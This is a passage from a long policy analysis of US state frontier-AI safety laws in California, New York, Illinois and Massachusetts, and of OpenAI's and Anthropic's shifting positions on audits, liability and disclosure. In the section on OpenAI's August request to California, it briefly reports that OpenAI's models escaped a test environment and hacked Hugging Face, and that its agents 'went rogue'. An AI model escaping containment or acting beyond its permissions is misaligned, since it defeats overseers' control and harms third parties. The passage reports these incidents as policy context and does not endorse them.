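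OpenAI's argument about start-ups is weaker. Lehane says in his July post that a patchwork diverts resources "especially at start-ups and small companies", but the revenue threshold spares most of them the heaviest duties. OpenAI also says frontier-safety requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. If states keep that threshold, most start-ups will have little to comply with, whether or not the laws match.

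### Whether support for audits shows good faith

OpenAI's support for audits is the best evidence that it wants more than the lightest possible rules. Calvin had expected it to urge Illinois to copy California and New York. Instead, it backed an audit requirement, which no state had yet imposed, and then put audits on its list for other states.

But Illinois requires a compliance audit, which a company can pass without proving that its models are safe. A large developer also already has staff and procedures that a smaller rival would have to add. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's federal proposals, saying that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does everything in them. Supporting such rules therefore requires less of OpenAI than it may appear. The rules are still useful, because a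 legal duty stops a company from quietly abandoning a practice when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI also backed a very different Illinois bill only weeks before it endorsed the one with audits. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that the company supported SB 3444, which would limit when people could sue developers over large-scale harm. The protection had conditions, including that the developer publish safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Because of these conditions, the bill may be compatible with OpenAI's June blueprint, which said liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". Still, OpenAI's support for audits did not extend to every form of accountability for developers.

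In August OpenAI asked California to go further than the state laws did, by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request came a month after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

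Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones. That would require the rules to eventually reach smaller companies, which the current revenue threshold largely prevents. OpenAI would benefit sooner if its large competitors had to adopt similar safeguards, which it said had caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and OpenAI could easily be motivated by both safety and competitive advantage.

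### How OpenAI's position changed as laws became stricter

OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois, even though they went beyond the California and New York laws. If it wanted only uniformity, it would have had good reason to oppose them. So OpenAI did not simply drop its support for matching laws when a stricter law became possible.

But OpenAI has usually backed state rules after legislators had already acted on them. It said in September that it "has supported" SB 53, which is true of its position after the law passed but leaves out its earlier lobbying. The Illinois bill was already moving through the legislature when OpenAI endorsed it. The four California bills had passed both chambers when OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsements could influence only Newsom's decision. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of those bills. The August request for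 monitoring is the main exception, because OpenAI made it without waiting for a state to pass such a rule.

Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also connects the September push to incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the timing, and so is a third, that the company needed to look responsible after a damaging summer.

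Stan is more sceptical and argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if judged by who writes the rules rather than by which government passes them. This explains the 2025 proposals well, because they would have let companies substitute voluntary commitments for state requirements. It fits the California bills that OpenAI at first declined to endorse less well. OpenAI seems willing to accept rules it would not have chosen, if they do not go too far beyond what it considers workable.

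OpenAI has not accepted every stricter proposal. The Next Web noted in September that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions against AI companies. Lehane warned states against highly technical reviews in the same month that the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill requiring regular independent evaluations. His post did not mention the bill, so the timing only suggests a connection, but in September OpenAI limited its stated support in Massachusetts to independent audits. OpenAI has come closest to backing state-level risk evaluation with SB 813, which it describes as including a way to approve assessors, without mentioning any duty for developers to hire one.

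## Anthropic's case for a stricter law in each new state

Anthropic also supports state laws on frontier models, but it wants each new state to add duties that earlier states left out. Cesar Fernandez, who heads the company's relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED in July 2026 that the transparency laws of 2025 were an important start, but that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's analysis for businesses that build on AI, reports that he told Politico much the same that month. Tokmakov calls the strategy a ratchet because each state can go further than the one before.

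### What Anthropic wants added

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments had to do more than require disclosure, and that they could not wait for Washington. It cited the progress of AI models, which could barely write code a few years earlier. In 2026, it said, its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

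In the framework it published with that statement, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers should have to:

- publish a report on the overall risk from their models at least every six months
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and let it publish its own view of the danger
- protect their whole development environment against outside attackers and insiders
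- pay penalties that increase with repeated violations and with global revenue.

The second duty is an independent risk evaluation, so it goes well beyond the compliance audit that Illinois requires.

Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the federal government and encouraged states to adapt it. It also wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Fernandez told WIRED that only the federal government should have this power, but said the conversation was still evolving. OpenAI also wants to leave the hardest national security decisions to the federal government, so the two companies disagree less on this point than readers might expect from their slogans.

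On some points, Anthropic asks for less than states already require. Its framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

### From SB 1047 to Massachusetts

Anthropic first tried to make a state bill less strict. In a July 2024 letter to the chair of the California Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as written. The bill would have let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted developers to choose the contents of their own safety plans, and the state to act mainly when a company failed to publish or follow its plan, or lied about it. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, narrow the whistleblower protections and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

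In exchange, Anthropic proposed that if a catastrophe happened, courts should consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. A company with a poor plan would be more likely to be held liable, even if someone else had misused its model. This would give developers an incentive to write good plans. But a large enough disaster could cost more than the company could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe.

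Legislators adopted many of the changes and rejected others. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign the bill. Anthropic also wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices.

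Anthropic published its stricter framework 22 months later, so it can fairly say it had expected to support firmer rules. But the best practices it was waiting for were still not established. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic calls frontier-AI evaluation a "young" discipline and acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It proposed stricter rules mainly because it thought the danger had grown.

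Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four days before the Assembly passed it. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, and it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". It suggested that lawmakers writing later laws reconsider the compute threshold, require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the rules. It did not suggest requiring audits, although an earlier draft of SB 53 had required them.

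New York does not fit well into a pattern of each new state passing a stricter law. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, but by then she had agreed changes that brought it close to California's law. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly criticised the version the legislature passed in June.

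The strategy is much easier to see in 2026, because Anthropic has pushed for a clear step beyond existing law in two states within the past year. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* includes a statement from Fernandez that Anthropic was the first AI lab to support the Illinois audit bill. In Massachusetts, the company is backing independent evaluations every four months.

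### When both companies back the same bill

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. Their support probably helped it pass, because opponents could not easily claim that the leading developers found audits unworkable. The bill still faced a fierce technology lobby that did not include these two companies, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

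OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the next state should copy the Illinois law. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to do so in letters to the conference committee and state senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Anthropic wanted Massachusetts to go further. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that this put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies.

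The two strategies can still help each other. OpenAI included audits in its recommendations for every state in the same month that Illinois became the first to require them. If Anthropic can help get a stricter law through one state, OpenAI may then recommend that law to the others. But OpenAI's approach can also weaken a strict bill to match the existing standard, as Calvin says happened in New York. The outcome depends a lot on whether the stricter bill becomes law before a governor or committee decides to align it with earlier states' laws.

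### Why a later state should go further

AI models improve faster than legislatures pass laws. A state that copied SB 53 in 2027 would adopt rules that legislators wrote with the models of early 2025 in mind. Anthropic's warning about cyberattacks shows why this could matter, although Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress how capable its own product is.

However, a law that let regulators update its requirements would deal with this problem more directly than a new statute in each state. Anthropic asked for regulators to have this power in 2025. In 2024, it had asked California to drop a proposed agency that would have issued safety guidance, partly because the agency would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models.

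Another argument for stricter state laws is that one state can test a rule before others adopt it. If audits in Illinois catch companies breaking their commitments and don't cost too much, other states will have good evidence for copying the requirement. If the audits produce only paperwork, those states can choose something else. A national rule would leave no states without it to compare against, and would probably be harder to repeal. A bad state rule would still have some effect in other states, though, since developers tend to use one safety framework everywhere.

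The timetable weakens this argument. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but the Massachusetts Senate voted to go further in the same month that Illinois enacted its law. Massachusetts will therefore decide before anyone can learn from the Illinois audits. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within a few years has good reason not to wait for the results, but is then arguing from urgency rather than from what another state's law has shown.

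In a June poll by MassINC (2026), 70% of Massachusetts voters said the state should lead on AI safety rules rather than wait for others. The results file has "Anthropic" in its name, so the company may have commissioned the poll. The question was also too broad to show much about whether voters want evaluations every four months rather than every year. In GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), Anthropic's Beauclarine Thomas said states were "absolutely in the driver's seat".

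### Would stricter rules help Anthropic's business?

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in 2025 that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the regulation he wanted. Amodei had just written in the *New York Times* against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The magazine said people should be sceptical whenever the head of an established company asks for more regulation.

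Regulation could help Anthropic because many compliance costs don't rise with sales. If independent evaluations cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. A company that already pays for such evaluations would have no new costs.

Fernandez replied that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million revenue threshold. That is true of most start-ups, but WIRED pointed to Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars and could become serious competitors. Anthropic's own framework could cover such companies sooner than the state laws do, even if they had no revenue. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' compute threshold, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million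 or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion.

There is a good safety reason for this proposal, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer hasn't sold anything yet. It would also put costs on some of Anthropic's most likely future rivals, so it would make sense for a company motivated by either safety or competition.

Anthropic's advantage over today's large developers is probably smaller. SB 53 required little new work from them, since the leading ones already had safety frameworks. Independent evaluations every four months could give Anthropic a bigger advantage if it is better prepared for them, but there appear to be no public figures on what they would cost Anthropic or its competitors.

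Anthropic also markets itself as the safety-conscious AI company, so campaigning for strict laws helps its image. But if the campaign succeeds, competitors will have to adopt some of the practices that set Anthropic apart. A company that cared only about its image might therefore prefer to campaign loudly for strict laws and see them fail. A strict law could still help Anthropic win customers if published evaluations showed that its models were safer, but the evaluators might find the opposite.

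A further objection is that Anthropic supports only rules it can easily meet. It told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 would be feasible "for companies like ours", and it said a year later that SB 53 would formalise what it and others already did. But a legal duty that is easy to meet now still limits what Anthropic can do later. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, and that it said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

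The Massachusetts proposal is also stricter than Anthropic's own framework about how often evaluations must happen. The Senate's text requires one at least every 120 days, while the framework would have evaluators review risk reports that come out at least every six months.

### Whether escalation creates conflicting rules

OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Law firms disagree about how inconsistent the existing laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork" (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), while Crowell & Moring described the three enacted laws as essentially a national framework (2026, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

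So far the stricter provisions have mostly added to earlier ones rather than contradicted them. Illinois, for example, requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems, with monthly updates to those who use it. A company can provide this without breaking California's law. But if each new state tried to improve on the last one's evaluations, the duplicated technical reviews that OpenAI fears would become more likely. A stricter state could avoid much of this duplication by accepting other states' evaluations while still adding duties of its own.

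There also needs to be a point at which new state laws stop getting stricter, because the burden of added duties would eventually outweigh the benefits. Anthropic has effectively suggested one by saying that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's strategy gives little guidance on when a state should simply copy another state's law.

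### Telling conviction from commercial interest

A company's support for a rule says most about its convictions when the rule would cost it more than its competitors, or when it opposes a protection that would benefit it. Timing matters too, since an endorsement can help a bill much more while its fate is uncertain. The two companies' records look like this:

| Bill or law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
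| California SB 1047 (2024) | asked for looser terms, then gave a cautious favourable view | objected and preferred federal rules |
| California SB 53 (2025) | endorsed it before the final votes | lobbied against it, then supported it as law |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | supported it | supported it |
| Illinois SB 3444, the liability shield (2026) | opposed it | supported it |
| Illinois SB 315, the audit law (2026) | first AI lab to support it | endorsed it before the governor signed |
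| Massachusetts independent evaluations (2026) | supports them | asks the state to copy Illinois |

Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is the best evidence that it acted from conviction. The Illinois bill could have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and the company worked to change or kill it, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Opposing the bill also suited Anthropic's public image, but it meant giving up protection that could have been worth a great deal after a disaster.

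Other evidence suggests ordinary business motives. Anthropic asked for looser terms when SB 1047 would have given the state more control over its precautions, and it has lobbied alongside other companies on California's data-centre bills. WIRED noted that frontier developers have put far less political effort into state laws on job losses, data centres and chatbots' effects on children than into laws on catastrophic risk. Many voters care more about the first three issues, but a company that sincerely considered catastrophe the greatest danger might well set the same priorities.

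OpenAI has shown less willingness to accept costs before it has to. In 2024 it said SB 1047 would create an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported, and it later lobbied against SB 53. Its support for the Illinois audits and its August request for stricter monitoring in California count in its favour, though by the time of that request it was already paying for similar safeguards.

Neither company appears to have campaigned for a state law that would clearly hurt it more than its main competitors. Massachusetts may provide a better test. If the state makes the evaluations law and an evaluator publishes a damaging report on Claude, Anthropic will have a strong reason to ask for looser rules. OpenAI will have to decide whether to ask other large states to match Massachusetts, as its argument for uniformity seems to require, or keep recommending the less demanding Illinois law.

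## The safety advocates' case that industry influence weakens the laws

Many safety advocates think the companies have already weakened frontier-AI law across the country, including in states whose laws they later praised. They have mostly made this case in comments on particular bills, but together the comments form an argument with four premises:

1. Companies have privileged access to governors at the stage when governors decide what to sign.
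2. The changes companies seek remove binding duties and leave disclosure.
3. Other states copy the text of the first laws.
4. The shared text then becomes the most that any state, or Congress, will require.

If all four are true, a company can weaken safety law nationally by shaping it in a few large states.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and then New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, say much the same about venture capitalists and trade groups. Investigative reporters Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press and David Dayen of *The American Prospect* describe the events in California and New York as parts of one national campaign.

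The fourth premise matters most. Without it, lobbying might weaken the first few laws, but a later state could still pass a stronger one.

### Access to governors

Gounardes told Winshell that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) while negotiating the chapter amendment. Bores also blamed pressure from Big Tech for Hochul's rewrite, according to Fox News. Companies had plenty of time to apply that pressure because New York's procedure let Hochul wait until the end of the year to decide. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill supported it, but its supporters still lost ground in private negotiations.

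But supporters of the bill also had access to Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her that brought in nearly $250,000. On the other side, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who backs Leading the Future, and the president of Tech:NYC helped her raise campaign money. Dayen's sources suggested that she left the bill on her desk for months to get as much as she could from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect government decisions.

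Company pressure may not explain Hochul's whole rewrite of the RAISE Act. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that, according to sources, Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group preferred some of the original bill's wording. Hochul may have found it safer to sign a text that another Democratic governor had already signed.

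In California, most of the late changes came before SB 53 reached Newsom. Scott Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that they resulted from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had requested each edit, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer". The first premise fits New York fairly well but is too narrow for California, because companies and the governor's office were both involved while the bill was still in the legislature.

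### From binding duties to disclosure

California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 before passing it. New York's RAISE Act still banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk when Hochul signed it, but the chapter amendment then removed the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model it has already released.

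The second premise understates the problem in one respect, because some of the cuts also weakened disclosure. An earlier draft of SB 53 required companies to report thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which is too late to prevent that harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that such thefts matter because someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

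The premise fits the events of 2026 less well. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, industry opposition led New York legislators to drop audits from an early version of the RAISE Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed audits in Illinois. OpenAI's decision pleasantly surprised Calvin, who told Politico that there was "some kind of complexity here that is genuinely tricky".

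OpenAI also told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444, although it had testified for the bill and the sponsor had called it an OpenAI initiative. The company gave up little by doing so, since experts had already told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. But its support for audits is harder to dismiss. The second premise now fits trade groups such as the American Innovators Network, which opposed the Illinois audit bill, better than the two leading developers.

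### Whether a copied law becomes the maximum

The third premise has good support. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's wording by about 95%. Lehane expects the large states' laws to serve as templates for other Democratic-led states. He models this on the state privacy laws that technology lobbyists helped spread. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

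But copying a frontier-safety law has a smaller effect than copying a privacy law. A state's privacy law gives rights only to its own residents, as Lapowsky points out, so people in a state without one go unprotected. SB 53 regulates the companies themselves, and they already have to comply with it in California. A New York copy mainly adds a second attorney general who can punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a copy and vetoing the bill. Copying a weak law therefore does little harm unless the state would otherwise have passed a stronger one.

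Another source told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it "suddenly become the ceiling". This did not quite happen, because legislators won back some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

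Lobbying in California did not keep audits out of Illinois, which then went further and required them from 2028. The audit duty that California dropped would have started in 2030, so the largest developers will now face audits two years earlier than they would have under the California draft alone.

The risk that a weak law becomes a ceiling is greater in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states can update a weak law fairly easily, while Congress can take years to amend one even when most people agree on the change. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, the weak version could last a long time.

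Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, is more hopeful, saying in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that alignment between California and New York could strengthen both laws against federal preemption. Dayen reported the opposite fear, that New York's retreat would make it harder for states to resist preemption.

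### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Critics often describe this kind of influence as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Almost all successful lobbying fits that definition, but people usually mean more narrowly that an industry has shaped the rules to serve its own interests at the public's expense.

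*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies the lawmakers want to regulate. None of this requires bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says that capture need not be corrupt.

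Regulatory capture can make rules too soft, which is what safety advocates usually allege. It can also produce rules that only established companies can afford to follow, which protects them from new competitors. Opponents of regulation often make this charge, as *Reason* did against Anthropic. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites the risk of capture to argue against centralised government regulation of AI, so its remedy is nearly the opposite of what safety advocates want.

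Critics can accuse a company of capture whatever it does. If OpenAI opposes audits, they can say it wants weak rules, and if it supports audits, they can say it wants to burden its rivals. A better approach is to ask who would pay the costs of complying with a particular rule.

The original RAISE Act bill, for example, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, but the final law puts its main duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares well-funded start-ups with little revenue. The change weakened the law, but it also helped the companies that a law designed to protect established developers from competition would keep out of the market.

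Rules can still favour some large companies over others. SB 53 required little new from Anthropic, but as Lawfare observed, it forces more openness from companies such as Elon Musk's xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing. That may give Anthropic an advantage, but one of the main reasons to have a law is to make the less careful companies catch up.

### Would a stronger law have survived?

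Defenders of the compromises usually argue that a modest law that passes does more good than a strong one that a governor vetoes. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, gave SB 53 a better chance because the bill required only transparency and relied on recommendations from Newsom's own working group. Newsom signed it. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists", making a similar case for passing a state law while waiting for a federal one.

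This defends the legislators well, but it does not clear the companies. The Center for AI Safety says Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly under pressure from industry lobbying. If lobbying made a strong law impossible to enact, SB 53 was both the best law available and a product of industry influence. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 1047's stronger provisions as "politically rejected", although both chambers of the legislature had accepted them and only the governor rejected them.

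Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. If they had not done so by 19 March 2026, the original, stricter text would have taken effect, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They kept to the agreement. Breaking it would have saved the stronger law but given Hochul good reason not to trust them on later bills.

### Disclosure as evidence, and company expertise

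Woodside criticized the late cuts but still defended SB 53. He called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy", because nobody yet knows exactly what harms AI will cause and the disclosures can help legislators target later rules. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes California's approach similarly. A commentator quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected consumers to use the disclosures too, as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices.

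But the evidence will only be as good as the disclosures. The expert report that Newsom commissioned cited the tobacco industry's history to argue that companies can distort public understanding and that their claims need independent checks. SB 53 has no systematic check of this kind. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, warns that the law's quarterly risk summaries could become a formality unless the state analyses them and shares what it learns.

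Woodside's argument also supports keeping the stricter rule on stolen model weights. Before writing the next law, legislators would want to know about a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Companies can also improve a bill by pointing out what would not work, but the resulting edit should fix the practical problem and keep the duty. The 2030 start date for California's audits allowed for the shortage of auditors while keeping the audit duty. Deleting that duty went much further than the shortage required.

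Some expert criticism never leads to a better bill. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticises writers who agree that targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk are needed but oppose each actual bill. In California, outsiders mostly cannot tell which changes were useful corrections and which were concessions, because legislators have not released their correspondence about the changes.

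### A first step or a lost opportunity

Advocates also disagree about how a weak law affects the chances of a stronger one. Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest law in the country when Hochul signed it, and a month later he told Winshell that "the battle over AI safety is only just beginning".

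On the pessimistic view, a weak law lets politicians claim success and move on. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". If legislators and voters mistake that appearance for protection, they will have less reason to ask for stronger laws.

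*What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, an online discussion among people concerned about AI risk, considers whether such laws might be mainly symbolic and help build a political coalition, do some good immediately, or lay the groundwork for later rules. One participant defended them as groundwork because they establish large training runs as something to regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason. On this view, the benefits come later, if independent auditors learn to tell whether a model is dangerous or deceptive and legislators then write stricter rules based on their findings.

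The value of a first law therefore depends heavily on whether legislators return to the subject. Illinois built on the earlier laws within a year, and California's legislature passed a bill on standards for AI auditors in 2026. Both are encouraging for people who accept weak laws as a start, though neither restored the ban on releasing dangerous models that New York gave up. Gounardes said he could not persuade Hochul's office in the negotiations but might "come back trying to fix that in the future".

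## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53 and the 2026 audit laws

California's legislature has passed bills on frontier AI three years in a row: SB 1047 in 2024, SB 53 in 2025, and a pair of bills on AI auditors and risk assessors in 2026. Most of the weakening happened at two points. The first was after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when Scott Wiener returned with a bill based on disclosure, mostly because of the veto and the advice of Newsom's expert group. The second was a week before the Assembly's final vote on SB 53, when legislators cut the bill back further. The evidence of industry influence is much stronger for these later cuts than for the earlier shift to disclosure.

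### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both chambers, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to stop their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This mostly meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something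 that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have been barred from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law that leaves a court to decide what a careful company would have done, instead of listing precautions in advance. Under SB 1047, the court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that wrote an undemanding protocol and fully followed it could therefore still have broken the law.

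Dario Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that Anthropic had worried about having to comply with "all these precise tests", which would quickly go out of date. The final text of SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tests, so his description fits it poorly. But developers would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat those tests, and the state would have written regulations for auditors, which could have made the system more rigid over time.

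SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But these fines would have applied only if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that simply failed to publish its protocol would probably have faced a court order to comply rather than a fine. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because it allows a fine for such a failure even if nobody is harmed.

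### The three versions compared

The middle column below shows SB 53 after the committee stage in July 2025, based mainly on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The last column follows the signed text on AGORA.

| Feature | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 after committee, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
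| Coverage | models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; some fine-tuned models; operators of large computing clusters | developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | main duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
| Standard of conduct | reasonable care to prevent critical harm | publish and implement the developer's own protocol | publish and comply with the developer's own framework |
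| Stopping a model | ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; full shutdown capability | developer must disclose whether it can shut a model down | no ban and no shutdown duty |
| Outside checks | yearly audit of compliance with the law, from 2026 | yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol, from 2030 | no audit; developer summarises how far third parties were involved |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats |
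| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Civil liability | state can seek damages, including punitive damages | no new right for the public to sue over harm | no new right for the public to sue over harm |
| Whistleblowers | all employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | all employees, plus contractors who work on risk | employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents |

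The two audit duties differed in when they started and in what the auditor would check. An SB 1047 auditor would have had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care. The July version of SB 53 required the auditor to check only whether the company was following its own protocol, which is a much easier test to pass.

### Why SB 53 started out milder than SB 1047

Some of the milder terms match requests that Anthropic made in its July 2024 letter about SB 1047. Legislators accepted some of the letter's requests in that bill's final text, under which courts would weigh the quality of a developer's protocol and fines would require harm or an imminent threat. But they kept broad whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the bill would still have created a new state body, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

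SB 53 as signed has a 15-day deadline, narrower whistleblower protections and no board, so Anthropic eventually got those terms too. The letter proves that Anthropic wanted them in 2024, but not that it asked for them again in 2025, and other developers probably wanted the same things.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). He objected to the bill's focus on the largest models and said that rules had to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In his veto message, he still said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

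Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose experts used historical case studies, modelling and empirical research to recommend an approach. The group published its final report in June 2025.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 before that report was ready, and at first the bill did not require AI companies to write safety frameworks. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the March version as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, before Wiener added the duties inspired by the working group's June report. That vote is therefore poor evidence that senators would have accepted the stronger July version.

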